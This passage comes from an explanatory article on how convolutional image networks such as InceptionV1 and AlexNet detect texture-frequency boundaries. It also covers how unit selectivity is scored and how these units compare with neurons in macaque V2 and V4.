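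A = max(0, H_left − H_right − L_left + L_right)

B = max(0, H_right − H_left − L_right + L_left)

Detector A responds most strongly to fine detail on the left, and B to fine detail on the right. A simple boundary unit adds the outputs of A and B. The arrows in the table show the effect of rectification.

| Image | Detector A | Detector B | Boundary unit, A + B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine left, coarse right | 2 → 2 | −2 → 0 | 2 |
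| Coarse left, fine right | −2 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 2 |
| Fine on both sides | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on both sides | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

Neither detector responds to a uniform texture, however much detail it contains, because the two halves cancel. Detecting a change from top to bottom takes the same four weights, arranged across the top and bottom halves. In the real filters, each column of weights tends to follow a 1-2-1 pattern, which reminded Schubert and colleagues of the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in brightness. A high-low frequency detector in effect finds edges in the fineness of detail. Martin and colleagues designed their boundary program to do something similar, by comparing the filter responses in the two halves of a disc.

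The example also shows how a detector can respond where no object ends. If the left half contains fine detail and the right half is blank, H_left is 1, the other three values are 0, and detector A gives 1. This may be why the real detectors respond to the lettering of a watermark.

### From a change in frequency to an object boundary

Unit 345 handles frequency as the toy boundary unit does. Its weights from the vertical high-low frequency detectors are positive along a vertical line, and they are about the same whether the detector responds to fine detail on the left or on the right. It therefore responds to both the left and right edges of a sharp bird against a blurred hedge. The network first builds a separate unit for each case (A and B) and then adds them together (A + B), as conv2d1 does with light and dark edges.

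A change in frequency is only one of the unit's inputs. Schubert and colleagues list three others:

- Edge units respond to a step in brightness, and some of them contribute the largest weights of all.
- Colour-contrast units respond to different colours on the two sides.
- End-of-line units respond where a line stops. When one object stands in front of another, lines on the farther object often stop at the nearer one's outline, as twigs do behind a bird.

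The unit adds these cues with different weights, so a boundary that lacks one cue can still activate it. At the wren's brown back, for example, brightness and colour change little, but the blurred hedge still differs from the sharp feathers in frequency. Because the unit computes a weighted sum, it can also respond to a strong combination of cues inside an object. A red and white stripe on an awning has an edge and a colour change, and the weights described so far would not prevent a response to it. Schubert and colleagues published tuning curves for the high-low frequency detectors and the two factors, but none showing how unit 345 responds to each cue alone. The evidence that it is an object boundary detector therefore comes from its weights and the images that activate it.

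A network can also use negative weights from the same detectors to detect that an object continues. Unit 314 in mixed3b responds to a double boundary. It has positive weights from detectors whose orientation fits a boundary at a given place, and strong negative weights where a boundary would break up the shape. The negative weights reduce the unit's response if the texture changes in a region that should be continuous.

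To find out what the network mainly uses the detectors for, Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in mixed3b by the size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. They measured size as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation. Eight of the top twenty units help with some form of boundary detection. Others use the detectors for bumps, lines, curves, an hourglass shape, or a texture surrounded by a different one.

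Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection "by far" the main use, but eight boundary units out of twenty is slightly weak evidence for that, and the article gives no baseline. A random twenty units from mixed3b would contain about two boundary units if one in ten units in the layer were of that kind, and nearly seven if one in three were. The true share is probably closer to one in ten, because boundary detectors are one of more than a dozen families in that layer. The ranking therefore supports a strong connection, though it can't show how much the boundary units depend on it.

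### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other networks. In each case, they report how far through the network the layer lies, which is its index divided by the total number of layers:

| Network | Layer | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | second convolutional layer | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
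| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Each counterpart is a single unit, so the researchers did not have to combine units to get a match. They describe each network as having its own family of detectors that together cover all directions. The agreement in depth is less exact than it looks, because AlexNet has so few layers that a shift of one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

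Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 (not the InceptionV4 network in the table) also gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor in each network. InceptionV1 passes its responses through a narrower set of channels between conv2d2 and mixed3a, which could have forced the weights into a few factors. But similar factors appeared in networks without this bottleneck, so it isn't needed to produce them. In AlexNet, the detectors take input directly from the first layer's filters, so a network can build them without a separate layer of "complex" units.

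All of these networks learned from ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this work. A version of AlexNet trained to recognize places also had candidate detectors, but Schubert and colleagues mention only down-up, left-right and up-down ones. They expect the detectors to form in networks trained on most practical sets of photographs, but accept that someone could construct an artificial set that doesn't produce them.

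Entezari and Bair (2019) provide independent evidence in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*. They searched about 36 million image patches for the ten that most excited and the ten that most suppressed each of the 256 units in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. Judging by eye, they classed 36 units as mainly selective for a boundary between sharp and blurred regions and another 16 as partly so. Schubert and colleagues found AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors in the same layer. The share is much larger than in mixed3a, where fifteen of 256 units are such detectors, but the two teams may have used different standards.

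One of these AlexNet units, number 41, behaves much like the toy detector. It responds most to patches with a blurred or blank region at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the reverse arrangement suppresses it most. Brightness may play a part, though, because the preferred patches also tend to go from light at the lower left to dark at the upper right.

Entezari and Bair's screening with blurred shapes missed most of the boundary units they later found by eye. Only unit 41 passed their stricter test, and a few others passed the looser one. They explain that blurring a whole shape can raise the response on one side of the receptive field and lower it on the other. Screening with uniformly blurred images could therefore miss such units in a network or a brain. Entezari and Bair also suggest that a classifier would learn the feature because birds and insects in these photographs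 are often in sharp focus against a blurred background, so blur helps to show where the object is.

Olah and colleagues tested the robustness of the later boundary detectors in a different way. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units came in sixteen rotated copies by design. Its equivalent of mixed3b contained boundary detectors, as well as curve and fur detectors. The rotated copies aren't evidence of robustness, but the boundary detectors are, because the design did not require any units to respond to boundaries. This evidence is encouraging rather than strong, since the network classified images very badly and the researchers matched its units to InceptionV1's by looking at them.

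### Where reading the weights breaks down

Much of the account depends on weights that researchers multiplied together across layers. To connect conv2d2 to mixed3a, they had to combine the weights into the bottleneck with the weights out of it. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call these products expanded weights in *Visualizing Weights*. Calculating them requires ignoring rectification or replacing it with a linear function.

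Unit 345 is their example of how expanded weights can mislead. In the toy version, fine detail on the left has a weight of +1 into detector A and −1 into detector B. The boundary unit adds A and B, so its expanded weight from fine detail on the left is 0, as are its other three expanded weights. Someone who read only these weights would conclude that texture has no effect on the unit. But fine detail can excite or suppress the real unit, depending on what lies on the other side. These effects cancel in the calculation because it omits the step that keeps them separate.

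This problem affects some parts of the account more than others. The step from the high-low frequency detectors to unit 345 connects neighbouring layers, and the researchers interpreted it in terms of the detectors, without tracing them back to conv2d2. The step from conv2d2 to mixed3a skips only the bottleneck, and the tuning curves show that the detectors respond as expected from the weights. The factors traced back to conv2d1 skip more rectification and have less support. *Visualizing Weights* proposes better tools, such as measuring how one unit affects another on a particular image, but leaves them for a later article.

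Nobody has examined the long tail of small weights, and *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that their importance is unknown. Each may do little, but hundreds of them could have a significant combined effect.

### What later work has checked

Researchers first identified both the fifteen detectors and the boundary units in mixed3b by eye. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, sorted mixed3b more automatically. A group crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns features that predict the layer's responses to 32 rotated and flipped versions of an image. A program can then measure whether one feature is a rotated or flipped copy of another. The resulting clusters largely matched the hand-made families and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

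That makes it less likely that the families in mixed3b merely reflect the judgment of the people who sorted them. However, the high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a, which Gorton did not analyse with this method. The method also measures how a feature changes as the image rotates. A curve feature returned to its starting point only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after half a turn. If unit 345 ignores which side is sharp, the corresponding boundary feature should also return after half a turn, but Gorton's examples do not include such a feature.

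Other work suggests that a unit may not correspond to one whole feature. Unit 376, which Gorton's earlier autoencoder study split into two features, also receives input from the high-low frequency detectors. Some of its weights may serve only its fur-specific feature, but a circuit diagram for the unit would combine the two features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses features that can each span several dimensions, and finds that a single one covers curves at every orientation. On this view, the separate curve detectors are parts of one continuous representation.

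The same may be true of the high-low frequency detectors. A Sobel-like pattern at any angle θ is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical one, weighted by cos θ and sin θ. If the fifteen detectors follow this rule, two numbers could describe how strongly detail changes at a point and in which direction, and the fifteen units would give overlapping information about those two numbers. This is a conjecture, but the rotating weight patterns make it reasonable.

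None of these studies tests whether unit 345 needs the high-low frequency detectors, since none of them silenced the detectors. Schubert and colleagues also did not build an artificial version of the circuit, the kind of test that gave the strongest evidence for the account of curve detectors. A direct test would set the outputs of the fifteen detectors to zero and show the network boundaries marked by only one cue. If unit 345 relies on these detectors, it should lose most of its response to a boundary marked by blur and keep its response to one marked by brightness. If it still responded to blur alone, the network must be getting that information another way, perhaps through the small weights.

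## How is selectivity turned into a number?

Researchers need to agree on which images to show and how to score the responses for it to be useful to predict that unit 345 will "lose most of its response", or to compare a unit with a neuron. The usual scores are simple ratios and correlations, but they can give conflicting results for the same unit, and several fail for units that often don't respond.

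### Textures, noise and shapes

Photographs of gravel and cloth differ in brightness, contrast and scale as well as in texture, so a unit's preference for one of them is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore synthesize pairs of images that share most of these properties. The textures in each pair usually come from the Portilla-Simoncelli method, which Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, describe in roughly these steps:

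1. Pass a black-and-white photograph of a texture through filters tuned to different orientations and spatial frequencies, like neurons in V1.
2. Record each filter's response and its squared energy, which imitates a V1 complex cell.
3. Calculate the correlations between these responses across orientations, spatial frequencies and nearby positions, and average them over the image.
4. Start from random noise and adjust it until its statistics match those of the photograph.

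Starting from different noise gives a different image with the same statistics. The images made from one photograph form a family, and each image is a sample. Averaging a unit's responses over many samples removes the effect of any one arrangement of pebbles or threads. Laskar and colleagues used 15 families of 15 samples each, with a noise image for every texture.

To make the noise, researchers treat the texture as a sum of light-dark waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2022), in *Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model*, kept the strengths and replaced the phases with those of a random image. The resulting spectrally matched noise has the same mix of fine and coarse detail at each orientation, but the waves no longer line up to form edges. A unit that responds equally to the texture and the noise may be responding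 only to that mix.

A naturalistic texture differs from its noise in many statistics at once, so the pair doesn't show which of them matters to the unit. Binary textures, which Victor and Conte developed, allow finer control. They are the kind of black-and-white pattern used in the rat experiment described earlier, in which a rule applies to one small tile. The strength of the rule is

s = p_even − p_odd

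where the two terms are the shares of tile placements with an even and an odd number of white pixels. If 75% of placements are even, *s* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In noise it is 0. A two-by-two block allows ten different tiles: a single pixel, four kinds of pair, four kinds of triple and the whole block.

Suppose someone colours the top row and left column of a grid black or white at random, then fills in the rest so that every two-by-two block has an even number of white pixels. The value of *s* for the whole block is 1, but *s* for neighbouring pairs stays near 0 because about half of them match, as in noise. A unit whose average response differs between this pattern and noise must be sensitive to a relation among at least four pixels. However, binary textures look little like the photographs a classifier was trained on, so a weak response to them is poor evidence that a unit ignores natural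 texture.

The standard stimuli for boundaries are the closed shapes that Pasupathy and Connor designed for recordings in V4. The 51 outlines combine convex and concave pieces in different ways, and each appears at up to eight rotations, giving 362 images. Because the same sharp point occurs on many different outlines, a researcher can separate a preference for the point from a preference for one whole shape. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed all 362 images to AlexNet as white shapes on black.

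### The modulation index and its faults

The modulation index compares a unit's response to naturalistic texture with its response to matched noise:

M = (r_texture − r_noise) / (r_texture + r_noise)

If a unit's response is 12 to texture and 8 to noise, M is (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = 0.2. Responses of 120 and 80 also give 0.2, so M can be compared between network units, whose activations have an arbitrary scale, and neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second. An M of 0 means the unit responds equally to both, and a negative M means it responds more to noise.

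Dividing by the sum makes the index unreliable when the sum is small. Responses of rectified units are often exactly zero. If the noise response is 0, M is 1 whether the texture response is 50 or 0.01, so a unit that barely responds to anything can get the highest possible score. If both responses are 0, the index is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Before rectification, responses can be negative, which can push the index above its intended maximum of 1. For example, a texture response of 3 and a noise response of −2 give an index of 5 / 1 = 5.

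The result also depends on whether responses are averaged before or after the index is computed. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to one texture sample and 10 to its noise, and with 1 to another sample and 0 to its noise. The two indices are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Adding up the responses first gives (11 − 10) / (11 + 10), or about 0.05. Averaging the indices lets one weak response make the unit look strongly selective, even though it has almost no preference overall.

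Zero responses are a practical problem for the model of V2 that Bowren and colleagues tested, which represents each image patch with a small number of active units. A penalty controls how many units are active. They calculated an index for each texture patch and its noise, and discarded pairs in which both responses were zero. With a penalty of 0.5, 15.2% of pairs remained, and with a penalty of 4.0, only 0.6% did. The average index rose with the penalty. At 2.5 it was about 0.11, close to a brain-imaging value for human V2, but that average came from only the 2.4% of pairs that produced any response.

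The rise is hard to interpret partly for the same reason. In a very sparse model, many of the remaining pairs probably have just one non-zero response, so their indices are exactly 1 or −1. The average of these values measures how often textures rather than noise activate a unit, but not how strongly. That may be reasonable to measure, but it differs from what the index measures in a neuron that fires to both images.

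Another score, d′, measures how well the responses separate texture from noise. It is the difference between the two average responses divided by the typical spread of the responses. With averages of 12 and 8, d′ is 2 if the spread is 2 and 0.5 if the spread is 8, although M is 0.2 in both cases. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports texture selectivity this way. For some of their tests, Ziemba and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random response to one set of images is larger than a random response to the other, and then converted it to d′.

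Comparing these scores between neurons and network units also requires care. Both respond differently to different samples, but a neuron's responses also vary because of noise, so the same preference for texture would usually give the network unit a higher d′.

### Preferring texture and being sensitive to it

The modulation index says nothing about shapes. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, put texture and shape on one scale. They worked with a digital twin of V4, a network fitted to recordings and then tested in place of the brain, and showed it the Pasupathy-Connor shapes and 112 photographed textures. Their texture preference index compares the average responses:

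TPI = (mean_texture − mean_shape) / (mean_texture + mean_shape)

Their shape-texture sensitivity index compares the spreads, measured as standard deviations (SD):

S = (SD_shape − SD_texture) / (SD_shape + SD_texture)

A positive TPI means a preference for texture, but a positive S means greater sensitivity to shape.

Suppose a unit responds to two shapes with 4 and 6, and to two textures with 1 and 9. Both averages are 5, so the TPI is 0. The standard deviations are 1 for shapes and 4 for textures, so S is (1 − 4) / (1 + 4) = −0.6. The unit responds equally to shapes and textures on average, but its response depends far more on which texture it sees than on which shape. S is more useful for finding units that distinguish bark from gravel, because a unit could respond strongly to every texture without distinguishing between them.

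The two indices mostly agreed across the V4 twin's cortical map, with a correlation of 0.83. However, their formulas imply a negative correlation if both indices follow the same preference. Bian and colleagues also describe a positive average of 0.18 on the sensitivity index as a slight bias towards texture, although by the formula it would be a bias towards shape. They most likely plotted the sensitivity index with its sign reversed, so it is worth checking the direction before reusing these numbers.

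Bian and colleagues preferred these indices to the plain ratio of the two spreads, which becomes enormous when one spread is close to zero. For example, spreads of 2 and 0.01 have a ratio of 200 but an index below 1. Bian and colleagues treated ratios between 2/3 and 3/2 as neutral, which corresponds to index values between −0.2 and 0.2. These indices have the same flaw as the modulation index, because a unit can score near 1 or −1 even when all its responses are tiny.

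The averages in the TPI included only responses above zero, which could reverse the result for a sparse unit. For example, a unit might respond with 5 to every texture, 10 to one shape and 0 to the other 99 shapes. Leaving out the zeros gives averages of 5 for textures and 10 for shapes, so the TPI is −0.33 and the unit appears to prefer shapes. Including them lowers the shape average to 0.1 and raises the TPI to 0.96.

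### Fitting a preference for boundary curvature

For boundaries, researchers usually want to know which piece of an outline a unit prefers, so a single ratio isn't enough. The APC model, short for angular position and curvature, describes a shape as a list of boundary elements. Each element has a curvature *c*, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp point, and an angle *a* that gives its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response to shape *i* is

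R_i = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

Here *j* runs over the elements of the shape, μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, σ_c and σ_a are the widths of the two preferences, and *k* sets the overall scale. Each exponential is 1 at the preferred value and falls towards 0 on either side, so their product is large only when an element has roughly the right curvature and is in roughly the right place.

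Pospisil and colleagues fitted the model to Conv2-113, unit 113 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. The unit's preferred curvature was 0.9 with a width of 0.39, and its preferred angle was 134° with a width of 22°. The unit therefore prefers a sharp point at the upper left. The table shows the model's prediction for several elements, with *k* set to 1.

| Boundary element | Curvature | Angle | Curvature term | Angle term | Product |
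| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp point, upper left | 0.9 | 134° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same point, turned by 22° | 0.9 | 156° | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Blunter point, upper left | 0.51 | 134° | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Blunter point, turned by 22° | 0.51 | 156° | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Sharp point, directly left | 0.9 | 180° | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Shallow dent, upper left | −0.3 | 134° | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

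The model uses only the element of each shape that is closest to the preference. A shape with the last two elements in the table, and none closer, gets a prediction of 0.11. Adding another sharp point on the left would not change that prediction.

Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each preference and width, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses to the 362 shapes. For Conv2-113 the correlation *r* was 0.76, so the model accounts for about 58% (0.76²) of the variation in the unit's responses. With so many combinations, one might fit well by chance, so they also shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and fitted the model again. After shuffling, 99% of units had an *r* below 0.07, whereas 99% had exceeded that value with their original responses.

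A good fit doesn't show that a unit detects object boundaries. The model's input is a list of curvatures and angles, not pixels, so it can't predict the unit's response to a photograph. The model could also closely fit a unit that only responds to a slanted line at one spot, because on these shapes the line is usually part of a pointed corner.

### Does the preference survive when the shape moves?

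Moving the shapes helps to tell these possibilities apart. If a unit responds to a point at the upper left of an object, it should still respond most strongly to the same shapes after they move a little. A unit that responds to a slanted line at one spot in the image will respond most strongly to different shapes, because other parts of the outlines now fall on that spot.

Pospisil and colleagues measured this with a translation-invariance score:

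TI = Σ Cov(**p**_i, **p**_j) / Σ SD(**p**_i) · SD(**p**_j)

where **p**_i is the list of responses to all the shapes at position *i*, and both sums run over every pair of different positions. The covariance, Cov, is large when the same shapes produce high responses at both positions. A score of 1 means that the pattern of preferences is the same everywhere, even if the responses get weaker towards the edge of the receptive field. A score of 0 means that the preferences at different positions are unrelated.

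For example, suppose three shapes produce responses of 20, 40 and 60 at the centre, 10, 20 and 30 a few pixels away, and 3, 2 and 1 near the edge. The order of the responses is the same at the first two positions but reversed near the edge. The ordinary correlations between pairs of positions are 1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33. TI is 0.74 because it gives little weight to the position near the edge, where the unit hardly responds. This weighting seems reasonable, but it means that a high TI can hide a change of preference near the edge.

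The score includes only positions where every shape fits inside the receptive field. Unit Conv2-113 scores 0.70. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to those at the centre. Measuring only the size of the response would have made the unit seem tolerant of changes in position.

### Describing a whole layer with a Gram matrix

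Texture can also be described by the responses of many units together. The Gram matrix described earlier does this by multiplying the responses of each pair of channels at every position and summing the products. Gatys and colleagues used it to synthesize textures in 2015, with a separate matrix for each of several layers.

If one channel has responses of 1, 0 and 2 at three positions, and another has 2, 0 and 1, their shared entry is (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 4. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both channels doesn't change the entry. If the second channel's responses become 0, 2 and 1 while the first channel's stay the same, the entry falls to 2. Each channel still has the same set of responses, so a score calculated for one channel at a time would not reflect the change.

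De Paolis and colleagues measured the distance between two images by subtracting one image's Gram matrix from the other's, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The synthesis algorithm adjusts pixels to reduce a similar error, a sum with a weight for each layer. When de Paolis and colleagues grouped images by distance, the groups matched human texture classes better in deeper layers, so results based on Gram matrices depend on which layers are used.

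The calculation doesn't subtract each channel's average, so the entries are not strictly correlations. Doubling every response multiplies every entry by four, so a change of contrast can look like a change of texture. The matrix is also hard to compare directly with recordings, because computing it requires the response of every channel at every position, whereas electrodes record perhaps a hundred neurons, each with its own receptive field. For a layer of 256 channels, the matrix has 32,896 different entries, none of which shows whether a particular unit is selective for texture.

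### Making a fair comparison with neurons

Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the unit and the neuron were tested differently, most obviously with stimuli of different sizes. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, found that most V2 neurons had only a modest preference for texture over noise in small patches, and that the preference grew with patch size. A network tested with patches too small for its receptive fields might therefore look less selective than V2 only because of the patch size.

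Laskar and colleagues approximately matched the receptive field sizes of V2 neurons and AlexNet's second-layer units. The average V2 receptive field covered about 150 pixels of a 256-pixel image. Shrinking the images by a factor of four reduced this to about 38 pixels. They also changed the spacing of AlexNet's first-layer filters so that a second-layer unit covered 39 pixels instead of 67. Pospisil and colleagues used shapes 32 pixels wide for every layer they compared, although the largest possible receptive field grows to 163 pixels by the fifth layer. They left out the first layer because its 11-pixel filters were too small to contain the shapes. The V4 experiments had scaled the shapes to each neuron's receptive field. Larger shapes gave much the same results in the network, so the mismatch probably had little effect in this comparison.

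The choice of textures can affect the modulation index as much as their size does. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* describes a model whose modulation indices were higher than those in earlier recordings, and suggests that using 97 texture families instead of 15 may partly explain this. The 2024 monkey experiment used the five families that had previously produced the strongest effect in V2. This choice is sensible for finding an effect, but an average over those five shouldn't be compared with an average over all 15.

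Sparse responses need a separate check. In AlexNet, 13% of units did not respond to any of the 362 shapes, and another 7% responded to exactly one. The APC model can fit a single response by choosing a very narrow preference, which shows almost nothing about the unit. Pospisil and colleagues measured sparseness with kurtosis, which is high when a few responses lie far from the average:

K = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)⁴ / σ⁴

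Here *n* is the number of shapes, x_i the response to shape *i*, x̄ the average response and σ the standard deviation. A unit that responds to only one of 362 shapes has a kurtosis of 360. Kurtosis in the V4 neurons ranged from 2.9 to 42, and the researchers excluded units outside that range. A unit that responds equally to some shapes and not at all to the rest would have to respond to at least nine to stay below 42.

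Neurons are noisy, and network units are not. The V4 recordings had three to five repeats of each shape, so some of the variation in a neuron's averages was chance, which no model could predict. Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how much of the variation was noise:

r²_corrected = (E − v) / (E + U − (m − 1)v)

where E is the variation that the model explains, U the variation it doesn't, *m* the number of shapes and *v* the noise variance left in each average. Suppose E is 250, U is 750, *m* is 362 and *v* is 1. The uncorrected *r* is √(250 / 1,000) = 0.50, and the corrected one is √(249 / 639) = 0.62. A correction of this kind can change the conclusion. The typical V4 neuron fitted the APC model slightly worse than the typical unit in most AlexNet layers before correction, and better than in any layer afterwards.

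Researchers can measure many more units in a network than neurons with an electrode. AlexNet has 22,096 units, counting each convolutional channel once. If a neuron's responses to the 362 shapes were pure noise, the best match among that many independent units would still have a correlation of about 0.2 by chance. Pospisil and colleagues therefore chose the best unit for each neuron using four-fifths of the shapes and tested the match on the remaining fifth.

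Laskar and colleagues matched the number of units instead, drawing 103 units at random 10,000 times. They also searched for the 103 units that best fitted the neurons. The random draws test whether a typical sample of the layer resembles V2, while the search tests whether any group of units in the layer does, which is a much easier standard to meet.

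## Do a network's texture units resemble neurons in V2?

They do in one respect. On average, neurons in V2 and units in AlexNet's second layer respond more strongly to naturalistic texture than to spectrally matched noise, while neurons in V1 and units in the first layer don't. It is unclear how much we can conclude from this, because models that work quite differently from AlexNet show the same preference.

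### The texture preference in V2

Neuroscientists had no agreed account of what V2 does, partly because no simple test reliably distinguished its neurons from those in V1. In *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates*, Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues (2013) found that naturalistic textures could distinguish them. They recorded from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in anaesthetized macaques, using 15 texture families with 15 samples each and a matching set of noise images. The average modulation index, which is the difference between the responses to texture and noise divided by their sum, was about 0.00 in V1 and 0.12 in V2. An index of 0.12 means a response about 27% stronger for texture than for noise. V2's preference for texture was stronger for some families than others, and this variation predicted how well people could tell texture from noise.

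A small example shows how a second stage of processing could produce such a preference. Suppose two V1-like filters respond as follows at four positions in an image, and a second-stage unit adds their responses, subtracts 2 and rectifies the result:

| Image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Sum | Second-stage unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texture | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
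| Noise | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

Each filter's response averages 1 for both images, so its modulation index is 0. The sums also have the same average for both images. But the second-stage unit averages 1 for the texture and 0.5 for the noise, which gives an index of 0.33. It responds more to the texture because the texture activates both filters in the same places, and the noise lacks that correlation.

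A texture neuron should also keep responding across different samples of one texture family, such as images of gravel with the stones in different places. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2*, tested this with the same recordings, which came from 13 monkeys. Each texture had appeared 20 times for a tenth of a second, so they could separate chance variation in a neuron's firing from variation between samples of one family and between families. Dividing the variation between families by the variation between samples gives a ratio that is high for a neuron whose response differs between gravel and cloth but changes little when the stones are rearranged.

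The typical ratio of variation between families to variation between samples was 0.40 in V1 and 0.63 in V2, so even in V2, the arrangement in a particular sample usually affected a neuron more than the texture family did. Only 29% of V2 neurons had responses that varied more between families than between samples, compared with 16% in V1. V2's larger receptive fields explain part of the difference between the areas, because they average over more of the texture. But receptive field size and other standard properties, such as orientation tuning, accounted for only 42% of the differences in this ratio among V2 neurons.

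Ziemba and colleagues also tried to identify the images from the responses of up to about 100 neurons at once. V2 neurons were better than V1 neurons for recognizing the texture family of a new sample, but worse for telling apart samples of the same family. Even with V2 neurons, telling samples apart was the easier task. V2 responses reflect texture statistics more than V1 responses do, but they still carry a great deal of information about where things are in the image.

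### From V2 to perception

All these recordings came from anaesthetized animals. In 2024, Ziemba and colleagues repeated the texture-noise comparison in two awake monkeys, recording from 280 V1 neurons and 442 V2 neurons. The table compares the average modulation indices.

| Monkeys | Texture families | V1 | V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anaesthetized | All 15 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Anaesthetized | The five with the strongest effect in V2 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
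| Awake | The same five | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The difference between the areas remained, but V2's average fell from 0.22 to 0.09 for the same five families. Ziemba and colleagues suggest that the drop is partly regression to the mean. They had picked the families with the highest scores, and some of those scores were probably high by chance. Regression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it should bring the average back towards 0.12, the figure for all 15 families, not below it. Anaesthesia and differences in which neurons the electrodes reached might also have contributed.

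The monkeys in this experiment also viewed images at several steps between noise and texture, and moved their eyes to show which of the two each image resembled more. To compare a neuron with the monkey, Ziemba and colleagues counted each response above a fixed number of spikes as a "texture" judgment, then measured how sharply these judgments changed as the image became more natural. The monkeys were about 18 times more sensitive than the average V1 neuron and 10 times more sensitive than the average V2 neuron. For V2 neurons that preferred texture to noise, the typical gap was about sevenfold. The gap might have been smaller if the researchers could have searched thousands of textures for the ones that suited each neuron, instead of choosing from five families.

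The neurons' firing did not reliably predict the monkeys' choices either. When the image was halfway between texture and noise, firing slightly predicted one monkey's choices but not the other's. In the first monkey, V1 firing predicted choices about as well as V2 firing, even though V1 neurons barely distinguish texture from noise. Ziemba and colleagues conclude that the signals behind texture perception probably continue to develop in areas after V2.

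Recordings from V4, the next area, are consistent with this. In *Gradual Development of Visual Texture-Selective Properties Between Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (2017), researchers adapted the textures to each neuron as they recorded, and concluded that texture selectivity builds up gradually from V2 to V4. V2 is therefore an early stage of texture processing, so a network layer that matched it perfectly would still leave out much of how monkeys and people perceive texture.

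### AlexNet before any fitting

Laskar and colleagues showed the 225 textures and 225 noise images from the V2 recordings to a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used the 48 first-layer filters that are selective for orientation and left out those that mostly respond to colour. They also used the 128 second-layer filters that take input from those 48. Taking each filter at four positions gave 192 first-layer units and 512 second-layer units.

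In random draws of 103 units, the second layer's average modulation index was 0.18, and 94% of its units had a positive index, meaning they preferred texture. The first layer's average was −0.04, and only 11% of its units had a positive index. Most first-layer units therefore slightly preferred noise, whereas V1 neurons show no preference overall. The change between AlexNet's first two layers is similar in kind to the change between V1 and V2, but larger.

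Textures that had a strong effect on the network's second layer tended to have a strong effect on V2 too, but the match was only moderate. Across the 15 texture families, the rank correlation was 0.65.

Laskar and colleagues also plotted each texture image as a point, placing images with similar patterns of response close together. With 103 V2 neurons, images from many texture families formed visible clusters. The clusters were much less clear with 103 units from AlexNet's second layer, and they needed 2,048 units to see them well. The families remained scattered even with 3,072 units from the first layer.

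The 2,048 network units are the same 128 filters at sixteen positions, so adding units mainly increases how much of each texture the population covers. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that one V2 neuron is equivalent to about twenty network units. The comparison also relies on visual inspection of plots whose layout can change with the algorithm's settings. Laskar and colleagues didn't calculate the ratio of family variation to sample variation for the network's units, which could be compared with V2's ratio of 0.63.

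### Choosing the units that fit best

A random draw might miss a group of units that resembles V2 closely, so Laskar and colleagues searched for one. They first removed units that gave no response to some family, which left 432 in the second layer. The target was a list of 15 numbers, V2's average modulation index for each texture family. The search started with the unit whose own indices came closest to the target. It then added whichever unit brought the group's average closest, and continued until the group had 103 units. The remaining error was

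E = √( Σ_f (t_f − m_f)² )

where t_f is V2's average index for family *f* and m_f is the average for the chosen units. To reduce overfitting, the researchers chose the units using one set of images and tested them on other samples of the same families. The error was 0.22, compared with 0.37 for a random group.

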